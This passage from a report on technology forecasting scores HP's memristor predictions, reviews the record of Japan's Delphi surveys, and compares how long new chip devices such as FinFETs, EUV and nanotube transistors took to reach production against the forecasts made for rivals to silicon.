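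Two months later HP dropped memristors from the first version of the Machine. The project would start with ordinary DRAM, move to phase-change memory (which stores a bit by melting and cooling a glassy material), and use memristors once they were ready. "We way over-associated this with the memristor," Fink said, as quoted in Engadget's *HP abandons futuristic tech for its futuristic supercomputer*. The 2017 prototype had optical links, 1,280 processor cores and 160 terabytes of DRAM, according to Scientific American's *HPE Debuts Its Next-Gen Computer--Sans Much-Anticipated Memristors*.

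In October 2015 HP made another attempt, joining the flash maker SanDisk (2015) to develop memory that would combine the speed of DRAM with the permanence of flash. The SSD Review's *HP and SanDisk Join The Storage Class Memory Parade* gave the target as 2018 to 2020, which was three to five years away. In April 2010, a product had been expected in three years.

### The marks

| Forecast | Due date | Mark |
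|---|---|---|
| HP, April 2010: memristors could one day succeed silicon on a larger scale | None | Unscorable |
| Williams, April 2010: a competitor to flash in three years, with at least twice the capacity | 2013 | Partial |
| Williams, August 2010: end-user products containing ReRAM, at about the price of flash | 2013 | Partial |
| Williams, October 2011: a replacement for flash within a year and a half | 2013 | Partial |
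| Williams, October 2011: a competitor to DRAM | 2015 | Missed |
| Williams, October 2011: memristors will then replace SRAM | None | Unscorable |
| Williams, 2012: something "technologically viable" by the end of next year | 2013 | Unscorable |
| HP, 2014: memristor memory modules | 2016 | Missed |
| HP, 2014: a computer built around memristors | 2020 | Missed |
| Scientific American, 2014: a replacement for the ordinary transistor may reach the market | 2020 | Missed |
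| HP and SanDisk, 2015: memory as fast as DRAM and as permanent as flash | 2020 | Missed |

The partial marks are generous. HP and Hynix never sold a memristor chip, but the rules give credit for a substrate's use regardless of who sells it, and other companies have since put small amounts of ReRAM into chips that would otherwise have used flash. The forecast about DRAM gets no partial mark because ReRAM has not replaced DRAM in any use. The 2012 forecast cannot be scored because Williams did not define "viable", though HP's position in 2014 and 2015 suggests that it would have failed under most definitions.

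Williams and Fink later said that people had misinterpreted the remarks about 2013. That claim is fair for the August 2010 remarks, in which Williams called the date a goal, but much less convincing for those of October 2011, when at least two outlets quoted him directly and the quotations agreed.

Scientific American's forecast went beyond the evidence in the article. The article's timetable was for memory modules, whose two-terminal devices lack gain, as HP's molecular switches did. Williams expected memristors to do some logic eventually, but gave no date.

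Sceptics did better, though they risked less. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, warned in Communications of the ACM's *Memristors* that people should be "very suspicious" of anyone who promotes a memory technology before building a large chip. His warning gave no date, so it can't be scored as a forecast, but it identified the gap in HP's evidence before the forecast dates had passed.

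### Why the chips did not arrive

A memristor memory is a crossbar, in which stray currents can cause reading errors. To read a cell, the circuit applies a voltage between its row and its column and measures the current. But current can also take a detour through three other cells, from the chosen row to another column, then to another row, then to the chosen column. Suppose the chosen cell is off, at 16,000 ohms, and the three cells on the detour are on, at 100 ohms each. The detour has a resistance of only 300 ohms, so it carries over 50 times as much current as the chosen cell, and the circuit reads a 0 as a 1. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 wires, each cell has almost a million such possible detours.

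Engineers can block the detours by adding a diode or a transistor to each cell, though this adds expense or takes up space. HP hoped to do without either. Nickel argued in the slides that the memristor's response was enough, because a memristor passes disproportionately little current at low voltage. On a detour the voltage is split among three cells, so each gets only part of it. This approach works only if the cells are very similar.

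Memristors were not similar enough to one another. Edwin Kan, a memory researcher at Cornell University, told MIT Technology Review that progress seemed to stall when companies tried to combine them into dense, reliable chips. Dmitri Strukov, lead author on HP's 2008 paper, said that single devices had switched trillions of times but that nobody had shown the same for large arrays. A one-gigabyte chip has eight billion cells, so a fault in one cell per million leaves 8,000 bad ones. In 2017, according to Scientific American, nobody could yet make large numbers of memristors reliable enough for commercial devices.

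Wear was a serious problem only for the DRAM forecast. A trillion writes is far more than flash can survive, but a program that rewrote the same DRAM cell every 100 nanoseconds would reach that number in about 28 hours. It would take over 30 years to reach the 10¹⁶ writes in Nickel's table.

Flash also improved in a way HP had not allowed for in its forecasts. Engineers expected flash cells to stop shrinking at about 20 nanometres, and HP hoped memristors would then replace flash. Flash makers instead stacked the cells in layers. Samsung began mass production of 24-layer flash in August 2013, almost exactly when Williams had said the memristor would arrive, and manufacturers now stack more than 300 layers. HP had planned to stack memristors too, but flash makers could fund the work from sales in a market already worth over $20 billion a year.

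Williams's explanation was that Hynix had reason to delay, but this cannot be the main cause. Although Hynix had another reason to be cautious, since it was developing magnetic memory with two other companies, HP's agreement was not exclusive, and Williams said that any chip factory could make memristors "tomorrow". Samsung had a larger team working on the technology than HP did, and several start-ups had no flash sales to protect, yet none of them replaced flash either. That points to the difficulty of making billions of uniform cells more cheaply than flash, which itself got cheaper every year.

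### Optane, which did reach the market

In July 2015, a month after HP changed its plans, Intel and the memory maker Micron announced 3D XPoint memory. They described it as 1,000 times faster than flash, according to eWeek's *HP, SanDisk to Develop Their Own Storage-Class Memory*. It was also a crossbar whose cells stored bits as high or low resistance, but analysts who took the chips apart found phase-change material, not a memristor's drifting vacancies. Each cell had its own selector to block stray currents.

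Intel started selling 3D XPoint under the name Optane in 2017, first in storage drives and from 2019 in modules that fitted into a server's memory slots. So two large chip companies had solved the array problem that HP had failed to solve, and customers could buy roughly what Williams had promised, a permanent memory much faster than flash.

Optane displaced neither flash nor DRAM. It was slower than DRAM and cost much more per bit than flash, so it made sense only for users who needed something in between. Low sales kept its cost high, which in turn limited sales. Micron abandoned it in 2021. Intel announced the end of the business in July 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory. Optane is the best evidence that a working chip would not have been enough for HP. With reliable cells, HP and Hynix might have had a niche product by about 2017, but they would still have needed to beat flash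 on price.

### Where resistive memory found buyers

Panasonic began selling a microcontroller with built-in ReRAM in 2013. Microcontrollers are small, cheap single-chip computers used in devices such as thermostats and blood-pressure monitors. bit-tech's *HP's The Machine to launch with memristor, photonics tech* (2014) described Panasonic's chip as almost the only such product on the market. In 2015 Knowm, a New Mexico company with five full-time employees, started selling chips with eight memristors each for $220, mainly to researchers, according to Electronics360's *Despite HP's Delays, Memristors are Now Available* (2016).

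The larger market has been memory built into other chips. A microcontroller must keep its program when the power is off, and flash is difficult to build alongside the small transistors of newer processes. Manufacturers can add ReRAM among the metal wiring above the transistors with few extra steps. TSMC offers it on several processes. The German chipmaker Infineon chose it in 2022 for a family of car microcontrollers, and Nordic Semiconductor uses it in its nRF54L wireless chips, which hold up to about two megabytes. These cells usually have a transistor each, which stops stray currents but gives up much of the density that made crossbars attractive. The lower density would be a serious drawback in a phone, which stores hundreds of gigabytes, but matters little at two megabytes.

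Embedded ReRAM is at least a niche product, and it is becoming a high-volume product in wireless chips. It replaces flash memory in a small part of the market where flash had become difficult to use, but silicon transistors still do all the computing in these chips.

Manufacturers also make all these devices in silicon chip factories. Hynix made HP's test memristors on silicon wafers, and Williams presented the familiar materials and processes as an advantage, since the industry would have resisted anything else. Even if the memristor had replaced flash, DRAM and SRAM on schedule, manufacturers would have needed the same factories to make it.

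Researchers are also trying to use memristors for AI calculations. In a crossbar, each cell can store one of a neural network's weights as a conductance (the inverse of resistance). The current through each cell equals the voltage on its row times the cell's conductance, and each column wire adds up the currents from its cells. The grid thus multiplies a list of numbers by a table in one step, without moving the weights to a processor. NeuRRAM, a research chip from 2022, did this with about three million resistive cells on top of ordinary silicon circuits.

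As with optical processors, small errors do little harm in this kind of work, but variation between cells still limits accuracy. The August 2026 review calls memristors "promising hardware platforms" for this kind of computing. Most of the chips are still demonstrations. Chua told Communications of the ACM around 2011 that brain-like machines were a more important use for memristors than storage but would come "in the next 50 years, not the next 10".

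## What large expert surveys forecast, and how often they were right

The forecasts about optical, DNA, molecular and memristor computing are a biased sample, because people remember famous failures. Japanese government surveys are a fairer test, because the organisers chose the technologies before anyone knew which would arrive. About every five years since 1971, the government has asked large numbers of experts when they expect each of hundreds of new technologies to arrive, from cancer drugs to railways, and researchers have later checked the forecasts.

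### How the surveys work

The surveys use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s. Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues (1994), in *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology*, trace its first trial to a 1948 attempt to predict the winners of horse races, though no record survives of how accurate it was.

In the Japanese version, the organisers list "topics", short statements such as "development of an HIV vaccine", and experts estimate when each will happen. The organisers then send the experts a summary of the answers and ask again, and some move towards the majority. The forecast is the median year. It includes the responses of experts who think a topic will not happen within the survey's 30 years as late answers, but leaves out "don't know" responses.

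*The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992) covered 1,149 topics, and 2,385 experts answered its final round. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government body, took over the surveys with that edition. Of the 151 people who answered the final round on information and electronics, 130 worked in research and development. Many therefore had a professional interest in the answers, but no single optimistic respondent could set a date.

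The wording of a topic shows how far the technology has to get. "Development" means a first prototype, or demonstration. "Practical use" means the first version that makes economic sense, roughly a niche product. "Widespread use" means that the technology is commonly used, but even this does not require it to displace the earlier technology.

Kuwahara and colleagues warn that specialists tend to be optimistic about developments they are involved in, and recommend also asking well-informed people who are not involved. They add that the method favours majority opinion, which can be a problem when a small minority is right. For the 1997 survey, experts forecast that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts filled in their questionnaires.

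### How often the topics came true

Panels of experts later sorted the topics into "fully realized", "partially realized" and "not realized". A topic was partially realized if some of its contents had come true, or if it had come true from some viewpoints but not all, according to Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011). This is a generous standard. At the end of 2009, the panels rated both space tourism around the earth and artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process as partially realized.

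The panels did not check whether the forecast year was right, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. A topic forecast for 1980 that came true in 1995 would count as a full success in a 1996 assessment.

In NISTEP's 1992 report, panels assessed 530 of the 644 topics from 1971 and judged that 28% had been fully realized and 64% fully or partially realized. Information topics did better than average, at 42% and 78%. The figures for industry and resources, the field that included new materials, were 27% and 47%.

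NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) reports a second assessment of the 1971 survey, made in 1996, which sorted the topics by due date.

| Due date | Years ahead | Fully realized by 1996 | Fully or partially realized by 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | Up to 9 | 45% | 86% |
| 1981–1985 | 10–14 | 37% | 76% |
| 1986–1990 | 15–19 | 20% | 59% |
| 1991–1995 | 20–24 | 9% | 35% |

Topics due after 1995 do not belong in this comparison, because their time was not yet up.

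Part of the decline comes from the method, which gave a topic due by 1980 at least 16 extra years to come true, but one due in 1995 only about one. Still, a topic that came true on time would also have been true in 1996, so at most 35% of the forecasts that looked 20 to 24 years ahead can have been right about the date, or 9% if only full successes count. That fits the low pass rate Fye et al. found for long-range forecasts when they did check dates.

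Yokoo reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had been fully or partially realized by the 2009 assessment. As a survey ages, the share of fully realized topics rises, but the share of unrealized topics stays at about 30%. More time therefore seems mostly to turn partial successes into full ones, while the other topics are never realized or stop being relevant.

Some of those failures were inevitable. Yokoo notes that the organisers sometimes listed mutually incompatible technologies as alternative futures, so not all of the technologies could succeed.

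The experts were sometimes too pessimistic as well. In each survey, 20 to 30% of the topics they expected to take more than 20 years had come true, at least partially, within 20 years. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came true more than five years early. Nine were in life science or medicine, and none was in electronics or materials.

A newer assessment found much the same overall rate. 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) assessed 1,596 topics from the three surveys that NISTEP ran from the early 1990s to 2001. The institute, a Japanese research foundation working for NISTEP, looked for evidence such as press releases and news stories, then asked experts about the unclear cases. About 70% of the topics were fully or partially realized, although the list included 147 topics from the 1992 survey that an earlier panel had already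 judged unrealized. The institute's summary gives no rates by field or due date, so it does not show how many topics on new computing media were realized.

Forecasts about rivals to silicon did much worse than these averages. The tables in the earlier sections contain 16 optimistic forecasts that looked ten years ahead or less and were clear enough to score. None was a hit, four were partial, two were late and ten missed. Under the Japanese rules, which do not penalize lateness, the two late ones would count as full successes. On that basis, 13% were fully realized and 38% were fully or partially realized, compared with 45% and 86% for the 1971 topics due by 1980.

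The comparison is rough because half of the 16 forecasts concern memristors, most of those came from HP, and the sample favours famous failures. But the gap is wide, and the good results for information topics suggest that computing is not unusually hard to forecast. The difficulty seems to have been specific to forecasts that named a new medium.

### New media in the surveys

The surveys contain a few forecasts about alternatives to silicon from people who were not promoting a product. In 1971 the experts considered "chemical calculation devices", which the panels still judged unrealized in 1996, two years after Adleman solved his seven-city puzzle with DNA.

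The 1971 survey also asked about large memories based on laser holography, which stores data as patterns of interfering light. NISTEP's 1992 report lists them as unrealized because of technical difficulty, and a version included in the 1976 survey was still unrealized in 1996.

In 1992 the experts expected that by 2015 there would be a prototype memory that wrote and read data at the molecular level and held at least a trillion bits per square centimetre. The Caltech and UCLA memory of 2007 reached only a tenth of that density. The 1997 survey had a separate heading for molecular and biological electronics, alongside microelectronics and optoelectronics.

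The most detailed forecasts about new computing media came from a committee of Japan's Economic Planning Agency (1991), which estimated dates for 101 technologies that it expected to affect the economy up to 2010 and beyond. Each member filled in forms on the technologies in their field instead of taking part in a Delphi survey, so two people, one from Hitachi and one from a bank's research institute, covered most of information and electronics.

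The committee used a stricter test than the Delphi surveys, counting a technology as having arrived when the first product went on sale and its maker could expect to earn a return. Its dates were therefore later than those in most forecasts, averaging 2019 for the 14 electronics items. The committee expected optical computing in 2020. A year before the committee's forecast, Alan Huang had suggested that supercomputers might be mostly photonic by 2000. The committee rated optical computing at 5 on a scale where 100 meant ready for use.

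The table compares these forecasts with others from the same two exercises that silicon could meet.

| Forecast | Due date | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| **New media** | | |
| Economic Planning Agency: chips that combine optical and electronic parts | 2010 | Hit |
| NISTEP, 1992: a prototype molecular-level memory with a trillion bits per square centimetre | 2015 | Missed |
| Economic Planning Agency: optical computing | 2020 | Partial |
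| Economic Planning Agency: superconducting devices | 2020 | Partial |
| Economic Planning Agency: biocomputers | 2020 | Unscorable |
| **Goals that silicon could meet** | | |
| Economic Planning Agency: one-gigabit random access memory | 2000 | Late |
| NISTEP, 1992: memory chips of about one gigabit in practical use | 2002 | Hit |
| NISTEP, 1992: technology that easily makes patterns with 10-nanometre line spacing | 2003 | Late |
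| NISTEP, 1992: computers in practical use that exceed 10 trillion operations per second | 2004 | Hit |
| Economic Planning Agency: computers with over 20,000 processing elements and a trillion operations per second | 2010 | Hit |

The only correct forecast for a new medium was in communications. By 2010 the American company Luxtera was selling optical cables whose chips had both optical and electronic parts. The committee had expected such chips to be made of gallium arsenide, but Luxtera used silicon.

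The optical computing forecast counts as partly correct because the committee's definition included optical data paths as well as processors and memories. Computer makers adopted optical data paths but not optical processors. The superconducting forecast also counts as partly correct. Companies have sold quantum computers built from Josephson junctions since 2011, but these machines do specialised work, and the committee had expected superconducting devices to gradually replace silicon ones.

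Nobody can judge whether the biocomputer forecast came true, because the committee admitted that no definite concept of a biocomputer existed. It listed some likely features, including parallel processing and the ability to learn, both of which silicon computers now have.

### How silicon did

All five forecasts that silicon could meet eventually came true, though some were late. Toshiba and SanDisk introduced a one-gigabit flash chip in 2001, and Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10 trillion operations per second in 2002. One-gigabit chips of ordinary working memory came a few years after the committee's date. The forecast about fine patterns was the worst of the five, since chipmakers took roughly two decades longer than expected to make lines as close together as it predicted.

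Ten forecasts are too few for a reliable success rate. The comparison is also not quite fair, because most topics in the second group named a level of performance that any technology could have reached, while forecasts about optical or molecular devices could be fulfilled only by those devices.

The committee expected optical computers to make machine translation possible and superconducting devices to lead to a full-fledged translation machine. It separately forecast automatic translation for around 2020. By then, good translation software running on silicon was in wide use.

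The experts predicted silicon's next steps much better than its limits. NISTEP's 1997 report stated that silicon could not be integrated further because of the wavelength of light. But chipmakers found ways to print details smaller than the wavelength of their light, and later switched to extreme ultraviolet, whose wavelength is less than a tenth of what leading factories used in 1997.

The Economic Planning Agency made a similar mistake about memory. It forecast a one-terabit chip for around 2030 and reported a general view that "mere extension of silicon technology" could not produce it. Intel and Micron introduced a one-terabit flash chip in 2018. The committee may have been thinking of working memory, where the largest chips still hold only tens of gigabits, so the forecast could still prove right in that narrower sense. Flash has also passed a trillion bits per square centimetre, the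 density forecast for molecules in the 1992 survey.

### Topics that a rival overtook

Technical problems were the most common reason why topics went unrealized, but in electronics and communications another technology often achieved the goal first. Yokoo attributes around 30% of the unrealized topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys to competition from other technologies. The figure appears to refer to those two fields, though Yokoo's wording is not entirely clear.

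For example, in 1987 the experts expected optical memory cards holding more than 10 gigabits to be in wide use by 1997, for uses such as digital books. People did get digital books and cheap ways to store them, but not on optical cards.

The questionnaire may have made this kind of failure easy to overlook. In the 1992 survey, experts could pick up to two obstacles to each topic from a list of eight, and they chose technical difficulty far more often than any other. The list did not include competing technologies. The closest option was cost, which covered the difficulty of making a product cheap enough to compete.

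Solar cells show that a technical goal can be met even when the forecast for a particular material is not. In 1971 the experts expected materials that convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and the survey panels later judged this topic realized. From 1987 the surveys included a topic on large cells with the same efficiency made of amorphous silicon, which has no regular crystal structure. The forecast date moved from 1998 to 2004, and in 2009 the survey panels still judged the topic unrealized. The next version of the topic was cheap thin-film cells with 20% efficiency by 2019, and it no longer specified the material.

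## How long other new devices took to reach the factory

Electronic computing has completed one change of substrate, from vacuum tubes to transistors, which took about 13 years from the first working transistor. Since then, chipmakers have put many new devices and tools into production while keeping silicon. These successes help show whether the forecasts for optical, DNA, molecular and memristor computing failed because new hardware is always slow to arrive or because replacing silicon is unusually hard.

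### From tubes to transistors

In a vacuum tube, a heated filament gives off electrons, and a metal grid lets them pass or holds them back. Heating the filaments takes a lot of power, and they burn out. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had almost 18,000 tubes and lost one every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum's *ENIAC tube change*.

AT&T had similar trouble with its telephone network. In 1945 Bell Labs began organising a group to look for semiconductor replacements for tubes and mechanical switches, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*. In December 1947 Bell Labs physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor, using a piece of germanium.

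AT&T's manufacturing arm was producing transistors commercially by 1952. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, describes these early devices as unreliable, difficult to make and usable only in a narrow temperature range. A team at Manchester University nevertheless demonstrated a prototype computer with 92 transistors in November 1953, and Bell Labs finished TRADIC, which had about 700, for the US Air Force in 1954. By 1960 new computer designs used only transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*. IBM's last big scientific computer to use vacuum tubes, the 709, had been out for only about a year when a transistor version replaced it.

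The first product thus came about five years after the first demonstration, and the new device displaced tubes in new designs about eight years after that. Many owners kept their existing tube machines running for years.

The Air Force had a use for the transistorized computer TRADIC because it was small and ran cool, even though it was expensive and no faster than the alternative. TRADIC was slightly slower than the tube computers of its day, and a transistor cost $20 when a tube cost $1, according to PBS's *The First Transistorized Computer* (1999). But TRADIC ran on less than 100 watts. A lighter version flew in a military aircraft, where it took over navigation and bombing control from an analog computer.

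By 1953 the American military was also funding pilot production lines at five companies (Mowery, 2011, *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*). It then bought 38% of American semiconductor shipments in 1955 and 48% in 1960. Costs fell by 20 to 30% each time the industry's total output doubled, so the military's purchases made transistors cheaper for other buyers.

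AT&T was facing an antitrust suit and did not want to look like a monopolist, so it charged other companies a $25,000 fee and taught them how to make transistors. After settling the suit in 1956, it licensed its patents to anyone at nominal rates.

The first transistors were made of germanium, and Texas Instruments began producing silicon ones in 1954. Silicon was harder to purify, but it worked over the wider range of temperatures that the military demanded. It also forms a good insulating oxide on its surface, which became a great advantage once engineers started putting whole circuits on one chip. Output of silicon devices overtook that of germanium devices in 1966, 12 years after Texas Instruments began making silicon transistors.

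Both changes happened while the industry was tiny. In 1955, American companies shipped only $40 million worth of semiconductors, so companies making silicon devices did not have to compete with decades of investment in germanium.

### Changes inside the silicon factory

The five changes below all kept silicon as the substrate. The lag runs from first demonstration to volume production.

| Change | First demonstration | Volume production | Lag |
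|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | 1984 (Toshiba) | 1988 (Intel) | 4 years |
| High-k gate insulators | About 2000 (university groups, with hafnium oxide) | 2007 (Intel) | About 7 years |
| Magnetic memory (MRAM) | 1995 (MIT and Tohoku University) | 2006 (Freescale) | 11 years |
| FinFET | 1989 (Hitachi) | 2011 (Intel) | 22 years |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986 (NTT) | 2019 (leading chipmakers) | 33 years |

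The median is 11 years, but it depends on the start date chosen for MRAM. The date used here is 1995, when researchers got a strong effect at room temperature from the kind of magnetic cell that later went on sale. Honeywell had made a weaker kind of magnetic memory in the 1980s, and counting from then would raise the median to 22 years. Freescale's chip also fits the term "volume production" only loosely, because it held only four megabits and sold mainly for specialised uses.

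The table includes these five changes because they succeeded. Their median is therefore a rough estimate of how long a successful change takes, and it can't be used to estimate the chance that a new device will succeed.

Flash reached the factory quickly because it was a small change to an existing device. Since 1971, manufacturers had been selling chips that stored each bit as charge on an insulated piece of silicon, as flash does. Users had to erase those chips with ultraviolet light. Toshiba's engineers found a compact way to erase a whole block of cells electrically.

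High-k insulators changed one layer of the transistor. The gate, the contact that switches a transistor on and off, sits on a thin insulating film. A thinner film gives the gate better control, and for decades chipmakers kept thinning the silicon dioxide they used, until electrons began to tunnel straight through it. The gate's control depends on its capacitance:

capacitance per unit area = k × ε₀ ÷ thickness

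ε₀ is a constant of nature and k is a property of the insulator. A material with six times the k of silicon dioxide can be six times as thick and give the same control, so far fewer electrons tunnel through it. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* put the new insulator's k at six to eight times that of silicon dioxide.

The difficulty was finding an insulator that worked with the rest of the transistor. Intel (2003) announced that it had identified a suitable one and the metals to go on top of it. Four years later, Intel engineers described the result in *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) as the first big redesign of CMOS transistors since the late 1960s. The industry's roadmap had set 2010 as the date for the chip generation that would need these materials, so Intel was about three years early.

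The FinFET changed the transistor's shape to reduce leakage. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the current from above, and when the transistor is very short, current leaks underneath. Chenming Hu of the University of California, Berkeley, compared this to trying to stop the water in a garden hose on a soggy lawn by pushing down with one finger. A FinFET raises the channel into a thin fin and wraps the gate around it, which is like pinching the hose from both sides.

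Hitachi showed a FinFET-type transistor in 1989, but chipmakers did not yet need it. Hu's group published its version in 1999, when many engineers doubted that transistors could shrink below 100 nanometres. Within months, Intel invited Hu to visit and asked how long the idea would take to reach production. "I said about 10 years, so I guess I was off by one," Hu recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011). *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (Rhodes, 2011) also reports that the Berkeley researchers made this estimate in 2000.

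Under the marking rules, the forecast is late by a year. It is still far better than the memristor forecasts, though Hu was also an inventor predicting the success of a new device. The FinFET used the same silicon as existing transistors, and the industry was going to need it on a fairly predictable date. Intel mainly had to learn to make billions of fins of uniform width and height and adapt its circuit designs to them.

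Hu proposed a second design at the same time as the FinFET. It kept the transistor flat but put it in a film of silicon about five nanometres thick, on top of an insulator. Chipmakers would have needed to change less in their own factories than for the FinFET, but they would have had to buy wafers with this film already on them, and nobody could supply any when Hu proposed the idea. The French company Soitec did not announce that it could make the film until around 2009. By then Intel was close to production with the FinFET, and the flat design ended up in a smaller market for low-power chips.

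Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV) took longest, although it only prints patterns on silicon wafers. Air and glass absorb its light, so the whole machine must operate in a vacuum and use mirrors to focus the light. Ordinary mirrors reflect very little of it, so Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first images using a new kind of mirror made of many alternating thin layers. His audience in 1986 was "highly skeptical", according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*.

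Even these mirrors lose about 30% of the light at each reflection, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), and the machine needs an extremely bright source. Printing small features was the easier part. AT&T printed lines 50 nanometres wide in 1990, as *EUV Lithography* reports, but its light came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator far too large to put beside every machine in a factory. Suppliers had to develop a compact source, the mirrors and much else before chipmakers could use EUV in volume in 2019.

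The delay therefore depended more on how many new things other companies had to learn to make than on how new the physics was. Flash and high-k insulators needed few changes to existing production lines. The resistive memory now used in some microcontrollers also reached buyers as a few extra layers on an ordinary chip. EUV, however, needed a new industry of suppliers.

### IBM's superconducting computer

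Reusing a silicon factory is not enough if the new device has to replace all of a computer's logic. IBM cancelled its superconducting project in 1983 even though it had money, a large staff and its own pilot production line.

By the end of 1956, about 100 people at IBM were working on the cryotron, a switch in which the magnetic field of one wire destroys the superconductivity of another. IBM's engineers got as far as a 40-bit memory chip with 135 cryotrons. The company dropped the last of this work in 1965, when it still could not reliably make the thin films it needed for cryotrons and other kinds of memory looked cheaper. Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen (2012), in *Superconductivity at IBM*, conclude that the cryotron missed its opportunity because its manufacturing was immature.

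The later project used Josephson junctions, each made of two superconductors separated by a very thin insulating barrier. Electrons cross the barrier in pairs, with no voltage, until the current exceeds a critical value and a voltage suddenly appears. The states with and without a voltage can represent 0 and 1.

IBM's junctions stayed in the voltage state once they had switched, so the power supply had to reverse direction at the end of every clock cycle to reset them. If it reversed too quickly, a few gates would fail to reset and give wrong answers in the next cycle, a failure engineers called punchthrough. Slowing the clock made it rarer but could not eliminate it.

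The speed of a single switch was a poor guide to the speed of a computer. In the late 1970s IBM's fastest gates took 13 picoseconds each, about as fast as silicon gates of the early 2000s. In the early 1980s IBM linked several chips to reproduce the most demanding signal path through a small computer. The signal had to pass through about ten levels of logic and cross between chips four times. One cycle took 3.7 nanoseconds, nearly 300 times as long as one gate, and the engineers saw no practical way to get the cycle much below one nanosecond.

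That test also left out the cache, the small fast memory beside a processor. The cache was behind schedule, so the team substituted a length of wire that delayed the signal for as long as a cache would have. IBM never got a robust version of the cache to work. By the late 1980s, it had made a slightly larger cache from ordinary silicon that was just as fast and worked at room temperature instead of in liquid helium.

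Manufacturing went fairly well. Critics had argued that nobody could control such thin barriers precisely enough to build computer chips, but by mid-1983 the pilot line was meeting most of its targets. Gallagher and colleagues worked at IBM and had some reason to defend its engineering, but the later success of MRAM, which relies on barriers of similar thickness, supports them on this point.

IBM had nearly cancelled its Josephson computer project earlier. In late 1980, 12 of the 15 members of an internal task force voted to cancel it, according to Mody (2016), in *Between research and development*. Joseph Logue, one of the three who disagreed, thought the technology might be good but badly managed, and he took over the project for two years. By the end, IBM expected a Josephson computer to be only about three times as fast as a silicon one when it went on sale, and expected that lead to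 shrink afterwards.

Press coverage was still enthusiastic shortly before the cancellation. National Geographic wrote in October 1982 that IBM hoped to have a prototype in a few years. When the magazine asked IBM's Lewis Branscomb whether the machine could be commercially significant, he was more careful, answering, "I'll tell you in the 1990s." A Japanese government programme that ran from 1981 to 1989, like IBM, concluded that silicon had improved too fast to catch.

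### Nanotubes and two-dimensional materials

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a tube about a nanometre wide. Two teams, at Delft University of Technology and at IBM, reported the first nanotube transistors in 1998, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How We’ll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand*. A nanotube carries current very well and is so thin that the transistor's gate can control it easily. But nanotubes do not all grow straight, and a misaligned one can short-circuit a logic gate. About a third of them behave like metal wires, which the transistor's gate cannot switch off.

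In 2013 Max Shulaker and colleagues at Stanford University built a computer from 178 nanotube transistors. It worked on one bit at a time and could count and sort numbers. To remove the metallic tubes, the researchers switched off all the others and then ran enough current to burn out the tubes that still conducted.

In 2019, Shulaker's group at MIT built a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 transistors, about half as many as Intel's 8086 chip of 1978. This time the researchers left some metallic tubes in place and avoided the combinations of logic gates that those tubes disturbed most. They estimated that this lowered the purity they needed from 99.999999% to 99.99%, which suppliers could already provide.

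IBM researchers placed and tested more than 10,000 nanotube transistors on a single chip in 2012. In 2014 Wilfried Haensch, who led the work, hoped to have the technology ready for commercial use soon after 2020, according to Fierce Network's *IBM predicts fast chips made nanotube transistors will arrive around 2020*. He expected silicon to reach its limit at the generation labelled 5 nanometres and said that "there really is nothing else".

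IBM made 2020 its goal because the industry's roadmap put the 5-nanometre generation in 2019, according to eeNews Europe's *IBM pledges nanotube transistor by 2020 or bust*. It based the date on when chipmakers would want a replacement for silicon rather than on when nanotubes would be ready. The same reasoning had worked for Hu because the FinFET needed only about a decade of further work. It failed for IBM because nanotubes were not ready by 2020 and 5-nanometre chips did not need them. TSMC began making those chips in volume that year with silicon FinFETs. The forecast was a miss, though IBM presented it as a goal.

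Nanotubes entered commercial factories in 2020, when Shulaker's team made test transistors at two American plants that normally produce silicon chips. Shulaker called the work "a giant step forward" (Future Timeline, 2020). But it was still a demonstration, and nanotube logic has not become a product 28 years after the first devices, more than twice the median lag in the table.

Newer candidates are two-dimensional materials, which are crystals one or a few atoms thick. The best known is molybdenum disulfide. Researchers made a good transistor from a single layer of it in 2011, and a simple one-bit processor followed in 2017. In April 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai described a processor with 5,900 such transistors that runs standard 32-bit instructions. Earlier circuits made from two-dimensional materials had at most a few hundred transistors, according to *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor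 based on two-dimensional semiconductors*.

Two months later a group at Pennsylvania State University described a simple computer that used molybdenum disulfide for one type of transistor and tungsten diselenide for the opposite type. CMOS uses the same paired design to keep power use low. Penn State's *World's first 2D, non-silicon computer developed* suggested that silicon's crown "may be slipping", but gave no date for silicon's replacement.

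The Fudan researchers were more modest. According to Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025), they acknowledged that silicon designs are well established and looked for openings in newer fields such as edge computing, which processes data in or near the device that collects it. A chip for such fields would be a niche product. Molybdenum disulfide took 14 years to get from one good transistor to 5,900. Nanotubes took 21 years to reach 14,000 transistors, and no product has followed in the seven years since.

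## Why the forecasts missed

New devices have taken between four and 33 years to get into silicon factories, so forecasts that allowed five or ten years were likely to be too early. Most forecasts for optical, DNA, molecular and memristor computing have still not come true.

### The combined scorecard

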